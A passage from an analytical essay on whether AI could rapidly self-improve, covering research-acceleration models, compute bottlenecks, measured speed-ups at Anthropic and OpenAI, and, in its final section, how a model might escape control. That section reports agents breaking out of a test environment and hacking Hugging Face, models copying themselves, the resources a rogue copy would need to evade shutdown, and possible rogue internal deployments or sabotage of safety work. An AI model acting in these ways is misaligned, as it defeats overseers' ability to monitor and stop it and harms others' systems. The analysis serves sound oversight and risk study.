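|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 1.44 times as long | 22 years | 22 years |
| 1 | The same | 40.5 months | 40.5 months |
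| 1.39 | 0.76 times as long | 17.3 months | 28.9 months |
| 2.09 | 0.60 times as long | 11.2 months | 28.5 months |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of the narrowest of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals. Without a minimum, they give times of 11 months and 22 years. With a minimum, it hardly matters how far r is above 1, because the training runs take up nearly all the time. Progress also levels off at a doubling every three months, which is only 1.5 times the starting pace, so it never becomes ten times as fast.

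Assuming only one doubling per training run is deliberately harsh, because a company that kept finding improvements while one model trained could put them all into the next. By the seventh doubling in the original sequence, AI researchers would be making more than three doublings' worth of discoveries in three months. The minimum also applies only if companies can't shorten training runs.

### Making the run shorter

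A company can use a more efficient method to train a better model in the same time, or an equally good model in less time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the effect of doing some of each. Its middle estimate is that software efficiency has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast. To make the whole round twice as fast, the company also has to halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

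The delay is proportionally larger if acceleration would otherwise have been quick. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings, and adding one more doubling increases that by nearly 40 percent, to 3.6. The calculation also assumes that engineers can always cut the running time in proportion to the computation. At some point they won't be able to, because a training run adjusts the weights in a long series of steps, each of which starts from the result of the last.

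Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model, which gives a much longer delay. In it, AI takes over all the research when training still takes 100 days and algorithms are already doubling in efficiency about once a month. Half of the chips search for better algorithms, and the other half continuously retrain the AI. In one version, the explosion would take five months without retraining and 16 months with it. In a slower version, it would take eight months without retraining and 27 with it. If the first training run takes 30 days instead of 100, the 16 months fall to ten.

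The two results differ because the first assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, while the second assumes that runs are still long when research becomes fully automated. Forethought concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely if the first fully automated researcher takes three months to train, unless improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large. Similarly, if the minimum in the calculation above were one month instead of three, the nine doublings would take 18 months, barely longer than with no minimum.

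A new training run also needs data, and an AI that has surpassed people will have to make its own. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this need will slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, partly because better algorithms learn more from the same data.

### Improving a model without a new run

A model gains much of its usefulness after the main training run. A company can give an existing model more reinforcement learning, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1, and make it noticeably better at long coding tasks without changing its size. It can also make the model cheaper to run, which immediately lets the company run more copies as AI researchers on the same budget. If enough progress came this way without making the model forget old skills, the length of a full training run would hardly limit how fast models improve.

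Changes to the harness are faster still. Chen and colleagues classify these methods by how long the benefit lasts. When a model revises its answer, the improvement ends with the task. If it adjusts its weights for one user or problem, the change may last a session. New tools and instructions in the harness can accumulate indefinitely. In some experiments, extra computation at this stage helped more than using a larger model.

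The evidence on revision is less encouraging. Chen and colleagues describe a well-known result in which models without outside feedback mostly failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made their answers worse. In a study of literary translation, revision improved the style of nine models' drafts more than their accuracy. Most newer systems therefore use something outside the model to find mistakes, such as a program that runs the code. In AI research, the best checks are experiments, which take time and chips.

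Ord thinks the fastest loops are likely to stop producing gains first. The harness is only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so improving it without changing the model inside can only help so much. This fits the self-improvement experiments so far, most of which level off quickly.

### Experiments need chips too

Shorter training runs don't shorten a round much if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments and other training that never reached a product.

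Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers when they asked whether more researchers could make up for a shortage of those chips. They looked at how four companies changed their mix of staff and chips as prices changed, and used this to estimate σ again, this time for labour and compute. If σ is above 1, each can readily replace the other, while below 1 a shortage of one holds back the other.

The first version of their model counts raw computation. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies responded by using far more computation per researcher. This gives a σ of 2.58, meaning that if researchers become twice as expensive relative to chips, companies use about six times as much computation per researcher.

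The second version counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Yet the share of their money that the companies spent on staff fell, presumably because they couldn't use researchers in place of experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

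So the two versions differ on a question Chan and colleagues left open, whether useful experiments must get bigger as the biggest models do. If they must, a software-driven explosion would require software progress to keep accelerating even with a fixed number of human researchers, and nothing suggests that it would.

The data can't settle this, partly because there are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that is closer to nine times training compute. A constant error would have little effect on the results, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both could be wrong, the second badly.

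Even a real bottleneck might leave room for a large speed-up. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which labour and compute are mild complements. If the two count equally, it looks like this:

research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.2 and a fixed number of chips, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows without limit. Starting from one unit of each, output rises from 1 towards (½)^(−5) = 32, close to Davidson's figure of about 30. A bottleneck this strong would eventually stop the acceleration, but only after AI progress had become about 30 times as fast.

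In the comments, Davidson accepted a reader's argument that the bottleneck is probably weaker than this, because the ratio of labour to compute has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. But he thought this argument was less powerful if researchers need nearly full-size experiments.

There is some evidence that algorithmic improvements do need more chips. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements which help large models most are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and check. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's ability is T × (the smaller of A and T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles the ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does nothing until the company gets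 more chips. They add that companies may have found algorithms of this kind because they expected to have more chips every year, and might look for different ones if the supply were fixed.

### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues also work out how useful AI would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself, with no growth in staff or chips. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which says how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster
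- the increase in research effort from a more capable AI
- the increase in capability from better algorithms.

The product of the three quantities has to exceed 1. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Rough estimates for the first and third quantities are 1 and 6.5, so the second has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

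The real figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of the model that Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

This is 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think the benefit per point is growing, so they don't rule out reaching the threshold soon.

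The result is sensitive to how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. They get a return to research of 1 by assuming that algorithms and research effort both triple each year (ln 3 ÷ ln 3). But they also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, which would raise the return to 2.1 (ln 10 ÷ ln 3) and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, so the 9 percent would be enough. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than everything else combined.

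Even if AI progress crosses the threshold, it may not stay above it, because AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose two parts each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls to 50.5% of the original, so training becomes just under twice as efficient, and further work on the cheaper part can save at most another 0.5% of the original cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It would look like the start of an explosion at first, then slow because the other part still accounted for nearly all the remaining cost.

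### Rounds that cannot shrink forever

Ord's paper combines these limits by considering how long one round of improvement takes. Some rounds take seconds, such as redesigning a harness. Better methods for the main training run take months to have an effect, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. For growth to become infinite at a definite date, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time. If the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. If the nth round instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the rounds still shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit.

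Real rounds will probably stop shrinking well before that. Ord expects growth to accelerate while AI takes over the work and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, each might improve the AI by a similar percentage, which would give steady exponential growth at a much higher rate. Later, progress would level off as the AI approached some limit, perhaps far above human ability.

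People living through the growth would find it hard to tell which phase had begun. Growth that rose from 10 percent a month to 20 and then 30 could keep rising in that pattern indefinitely without reaching infinity, though many people would conclude that it was heading there. Measurements of r over a short period can mislead in the same way, because later developments can reverse them. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading companies to report how long their rounds take, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning.

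Ord said in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But he warns in his paper that a limit on how short the rounds can get shouldn't reassure us much. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

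## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The leading AI companies now use their own models to build the next ones, so estimates of how fast AI could improve AI no longer have to rely on theory alone. Most figures they publish count code or completed tasks, which are easy to measure but only loosely related to progress. The evaluation organisation METR has tried to measure whether the models themselves are improving faster.

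### Counting code and tasks

Tom's Hardware reports that in May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's new code and succeeded at 76 percent of the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another internal test, Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up a training program. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside the company audited these figures, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public.

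Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how eight times as much code affects research output. If output is proportional to code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3), eight times as much code with no change in the other work doubles it, since 8^(1/3) = 2. Every model Kwa tried gave a gain of more than two. All of them assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

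A more direct measure is the share of research that AI does. Chan and colleagues reported that this share rose at Anthropic from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August, counting only work that AI did with high-level human supervision. By Newman's formula, handing over 26 percent of the work is like having 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as many researchers, not counting the help that AI gives with the other 74 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish this share, along with how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide up their chips.

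Asking people how much AI helps them is less reliable. In a May survey by METR (2026), people thought AI tools let them work three times as fast but increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt even the lower figures. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

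An experiment avoids some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain from changing models, but the trial was small and covered only one task, and making code run faster is the sort of work that AI does best.

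### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

If AI makes researchers more productive, models should start to improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this speedup. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a small team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

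METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score described earlier. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before then:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
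| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for Anthropic | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

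The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise didn't change. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This may help explain why Naam saw no acceleration in September. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

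METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Most of the acceleration so far therefore seems to come from AI helping researchers rather than replacing them.

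METR also looked for anything that might stop the pace from rising further, and found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This matters for FOOM because scarce chips and harder problems are the main reasons to expect a slowdown. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked or what it would have counted as a bottleneck.

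Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of how fast algorithms were improving. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgment. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

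Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR used figures from that version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator. The agreement makes it less likely that METR misread the data, but both estimates rely on Anthropic's records.

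Most benchmark tasks are well specified, and the best models score close to the maximum on more and more benchmarks. METR is therefore unsure how far the result applies to messier work, which includes much of AI research.

### How much of the credit belongs to chips

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company also uses compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

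software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also gives them K times as much compute. Progress then goes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast, with labour responsible for 55 percent of the gain (measured in logarithms) and compute for the other 45. Applying this to the 80 percent that METR attributes to AI gives:

AI: 0.55 × 80 = 44 percent

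research compute: 0.45 × 80 = 36 percent

The remaining 20 percent has other causes, as before, so AI's share falls below half.

The calculation assumes that Anthropic did what would pay best and could keep getting research compute at the same cost per unit. It does not use records of how many chips the company's researchers received. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the argument, reports that Tadepalli thinks the cost assumption is probably false. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers, and either could get more expensive as it needs more. If so, the company would add fewer chips, and AI would deserve more of the credit for the acceleration.

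For AI to account for 80 percent of the combined effect of labour and research compute, instead of 55 percent, the cost of an extra unit would have to rise steeply, by about 2.5-fold with every doubling. According to the same summary, Anthropic's researchers told METR that they could now try many more ideas at once, and one named compute as a remaining bottleneck. Their accounts fit Tadepalli's explanation, though they don't include a figure for how much compute was added.

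Part of the disagreement is about how much of the gain to credit to AI. If the extra chips were useful only because AI had given researchers more to test, METR could fairly credit AI with the whole gain. But separating AI's contribution from that of the chips matters for a software-driven intelligence explosion, where the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. In Tadepalli's formula, researchers who are twice as productive double the pace if they also get twice the compute, but multiply it by only 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 if they don't. To double it without more compute, they would have to be about 3.5 times as productive.

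The formula also assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu could not tell from their data whether it can. If it can't, AI would contribute even less with a fixed stock of chips.

### Cotra: superintelligence within a year

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, draws a much more dramatic conclusion from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra first asks how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace.

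Models improve through more training compute and better methods, and AI has mainly sped up the improvement in methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the pace then requires four units a year. If compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, which is three times as much as before. If methods had contributed two-thirds of the progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it is due to AI.

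Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods:

2² = 4 to 3² = 9

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. This would be like giving each researcher ten days of work time per calendar day, which would help far more than having ten times as many researchers.

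The estimate also depends on how much Anthropic increased its research compute. If compute grew in step with productivity, a two- to threefold gain in methods would need only a two- to threefold gain in labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Cotra notes that staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from internal models, close to her estimate. But people are poor judges of their own productivity gains. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, thought it very unlikely that AI helped the company as much as having every employee work four times as fast.

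Cotra's next step is to suppose that the acceleration compounds. She calls the resulting forecast of superintelligence within a year a "naive extrapolation".

A simple calculation, which is not Cotra's own, shows how a doubled pace could lead so quickly to something extreme. Over the past year, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. Suppose that each further block of progress of that size doubles the pace again. The next block takes six months, then three, then one and a half, and infinitely many blocks fit into a year. The result is very different if each block raises the pace by less:

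| Effect of each block on the pace | Next block | Block after that | Four blocks in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 6 months | 3 months | 11 months |
| Raises it by 20 percent | 10 months | 8.3 months | 31 months |
| Leaves it at twice the old rate | 12 months | 12 months | 48 months |

All three rows are consistent with a pace that has doubled so far. The first row requires AI's help to keep growing fast enough to overcome harder ideas, limited chips and training time. METR's finding that there are no obvious bottlenecks supports this for the coming year, but it doesn't show that the pace will keep doubling. Other extrapolations are slower. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's data on automated research and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

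Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it might soon meet this definition, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

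### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Evidence from a second company appeared on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published how well OpenAI's models predict text after the main training run and before reinforcement learning. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen in training. For each token, the calculation takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

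loss = average of −ln(p)

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of models going back to GPT-3.5, where a loss of zero would mean perfect prediction. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives the right token rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and has risen by about 17 percent a year since.

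This is surprising because standard scaling laws predict that each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. A sudden acceleration therefore suggests that OpenAI found better methods, used much more compute, or both.

People, rather than AI, may have found the methods. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its main training runs, and that solving the problem let it apply all the human research from that period and use computing power it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

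Loss fell by roughly 0.12 between February and November, at a rate of 0.156 a year, and by roughly 0.04 in the two years before that. Spread evenly over the whole period, the fall would be about 0.06 a year, with no sudden speed-up. That is still faster than the old rate of 0.022 a year, but the old rate was low partly because of the delay. The sevenfold figure is therefore poor evidence that research itself became seven times as fast.

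The data have other weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens. Ord worries the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Loss also leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Progress from 2023 to late 2025 was therefore much faster than the loss curve suggests. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in December, also stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Benchmark scores include the gains from reinforcement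 learning, so METR's estimate of about twice the old pace is the better guide to overall progress.

Pachocki thinks a burst of new training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. If he is right, delayed human research will soon no longer explain the progress, because OpenAI can release its backlog only once.

### One jump or a continuing rise

A doubled pace is far from FOOM in its original sense. Making a year's worth of earlier progress in a month would require 12 times the old pace, or between two and three more doublings, and making it in a day would require 365 times the old pace, or seven to eight more doublings.

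Progress has also sped up before without its pace continuing to double. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, when companies were turning to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. That acceleration was almost as large as the one METR found, and it came mainly from a new method.

The test for FOOM is therefore whether the pace keeps rising. METR's figure of 1.9 can't show this, because it is an average over a year. The pace could have jumped to 1.9 times the old rate in October 2025 and stayed there, or climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8 times the old rate, and the average would be the same. If the pace stays level at 1.9, next year's average will be 1.9 again. If it keeps climbing at the same rate, it will reach 4.6 times the old rate by October 2027, and next year's average will be 3.7.

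Those two outcomes should be easy to tell apart if the benchmarks are still hard enough to measure progress. But a lower figure wouldn't necessarily mean that AI had become less useful for research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the industry to slow down. If companies do, the pace could fall even if the feedback would otherwise have raised it.

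## Whether a model could leave institutional control

AI companies can slow down, as Amodei wants, only if they control their models. Sceptics about FOOM see this control as an obstacle, but their objection combines three questions. Could a copy of a model run outside its company? Could a model inside the company come to direct its own development? And if people noticed that an AI's abilities were rising very fast, could they stop it?

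A model could FOOM without escaping. The workforce of copies described earlier would do all its work in the company's data centres, with the managers' approval.

An escape doesn't require FOOM either. In September 2026, Amodei warned that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). He described a network of AI bots, linked by malware, that could do billions of dollars of damage. The bots could do that damage without becoming more intelligent after they escaped.

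### What a copy outside would need

METR described the threat of "rogue replication" in 2024. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as one or more agents gaining the ability to copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. They then form a population that keeps running without anyone's permission after its original task has ended. If the copies are on many organisations' machines, no single organisation has the authority to shut them all down.

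According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), an AI system would need to do four things to sustain itself: work without human supervision, obtain and spend its own money and computing power, survive the loss of any one machine, and adapt when conditions change. In practice, a language model would need a copy of its weights, chips that can hold them, money to pay for the chips, and a way to avoid being noticed by people who could cut it off.

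Meeting these requirements would let a copy survive, but improving itself would take far more. The example model could run on sixteen rented H100 chips for $32 an hour. To train a successor of the same size, it would need something like the 4,000 chips that Mistral used for about two months. At the same price of $2 per chip per hour, that comes to:

4,000 chips × 1,440 hours × $2 ≈ $11.5 million

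On sixteen chips, the same training run would take 250 times as long, or about 42 years.

| Requirement | To keep running | To train a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1 terabyte of weights | Trillions of tokens of training text |
| Chips | 16 | About 4,000 for two months |
| Money | About $23,000 a month | About $11.5 million |
| Staying unnoticed | Harder the longer it runs | Harder still, because few customers rent thousands of chips |

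The $11.5 million covers only the final training run. To build a better successor, rather than another model like itself, a copy would also have to pay for experiments, which use most of the computing power at AI companies.

Money is probably the weakest of these barriers. The sixteen chips can run 56 AI workers at once, so the copy would break even if each worker earned 57 cents an hour. If they earned more, it could rent more machines, but that would make it easier to notice. Stealing computing power would save the rent, but a training run needs thousands of chips that can exchange data quickly, and these are mostly in large data centres whose owners keep track of them.

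An outside copy could still improve its harness or make small updates to its weights, though the gains from such changes have so far been limited. The companies would be improving their own models on hundreds of thousands of chips. If the cost of a fixed ability kept falling 13-fold a year, defenders could buy the ability the copy had when it escaped for a thirteenth of the price a year later. The copy could switch to a newer open-weight model, which defenders could also use.

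This argument is much less reassuring about the damage an outside copy could do than about its chances of catching up with the companies. A copy that never improved could still break into computers, and might need to succeed only once. The argument also fails if Byrnes is right that a brain-like AI could train on a single gaming chip, because an outside copy would then have enough hardware to improve itself.

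### How close models have come to escaping

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models could not reliably complete key steps in replicating themselves, such as passing the identity checks of companies that rent out computing power. Agents reliably failed at longer tasks and often lost track of what they had done. The only demonstrations of models evading shutdown were in certain laboratory settings.

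These findings may already be out of date. The same report estimated that the length of task an agent can complete had doubled every seven months since 2019, while Chan and colleagues put the doubling time at about three months since 2024. At those rates, agents would be able to complete tasks 2.7 to 10 times as long after the ten months from February to December. That weakens the claim that agents lose track too soon to survive on their own, though it doesn't get them through an identity check.

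In May, the research group Palisade reported that AI models had copied themselves onto other machines without human help. Some experts quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* thought the models were unlikely to manage this in the real world, because the test systems were too easy to break into.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said that OpenAI's system had not gone rogue, because it was doing what people had asked, though by cheating. The computer scientist Vishal Misra also told Ortutay that the agents did what their training had taught them, and blamed very lax security.

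Both are reasonable answers to anyone who thinks the agents rebelled. But a company can lose control of an agent that is still pursuing the goal it was given, so the lack of a rebellion is not very reassuring. Misra's point about security is more encouraging, because companies know how to improve security, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee which goals a model will pursue.

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes between breaking into other people's systems, breaking out of a restricted environment, escaping fully and infiltrating an organisation from inside. As of October, AI agents had broken in and broken out, but full escape and infiltration remained hypothetical.

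### Models that are already outside

Some models have already left their makers' control without escaping, because the companies published the weights. Anyone can download Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8, and their makers can't recall the copies or switch them off. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, open models will match the best closed models about four months later, even if companies guard the closed weights perfectly.

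No open-weight model has yet begun runaway self-improvement on its own, which suggests that being outside a company's control is not enough for FOOM at present levels of ability. People decide what most of these models do and pay for the chips they run on. The greater worry for self-improvement is probably that another organisation with a large data centre could use an open-weight model to run a workforce of AI researchers. The model would then be outside its maker's control but still under an institution's.

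### Taking control from inside

An AI company already has the chips that a copy of its model would struggle to get outside the company. Epoch AI estimates that a thousandth of OpenAI's inference capacity in 2025 was about 480 H100s. That is enough for 30 of the sixteen-chip machines, which could run 1,680 copies of the example model at once. The size of the weights and the cost of running them therefore do not protect against a model that misuses its own company's computers.

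*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warned that AI agents might sabotage safety work or set up an unauthorised deployment on the developer's own servers, where harmful capabilities could grow out of control. The cause might be an AI with the wrong goals or a rogue employee.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

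METR concluded that the models it assessed could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so the assessment is a poor guide to the models of December 2026. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment late in the year.

The companies could also have withdrawn at any point before they approved what METR wanted to publish about them, so a company with something serious to hide could have left without the public finding out. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

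A model might also come to direct its own development without any secret deployment, because the company keeps giving it more of the work. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, quotes Amodei's description of the extreme case in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). In that case, AI models build their successor, which builds the next, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He says AI can't do it yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

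### Whether people can still oversee the work

Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the research, they lose the chance to spot problems and the expertise to fix them. A model with the wrong goals could then influence its successors. Other AIs cannot yet check the work reliably, and recent models have become harder to oversee.

The amount of work to check would be a problem even if every model were honest. Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI researchers, the lowest of the earlier estimates, and each writes 500,000 tokens a day. That is 5 billion tokens a day in total, or about 3.75 billion words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 115,000 words, so reading everything would take more than 32,000 people. People would have to read samples and summaries instead, and AI would probably write the summaries.

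The usual reply is that a company can monitor the work automatically and halt it if something looks wrong. While a model runs on the company's servers, the company controls the electricity and the network, can refuse to start a training run, and can restore an earlier version of the weights, but nobody has these powers over an escaped copy. Chan and colleagues recommend strengthening the company's control by monitoring automated research closely, preparing ways to pause particular jobs, and keeping some systems on networks with no outside connection.

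The ability to pause is a good reply if an AI does something obviously wrong. It is less convincing if the research appears to be going well but people gradually stop understanding it. The company would then have little reason to pause, because it would see better models and higher revenue.

In August, people at Anthropic were still closely involved in about three-quarters of the research. Oversight will become harder as that share falls, and competition gives companies a reason to let it fall quickly.

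### Stopping a rise that people have noticed

Anthropic's latest decision shows that a company can hold back a training run before anything has gone wrong. It delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to Amodei's announcement, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

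Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project used its own model of AI progress to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

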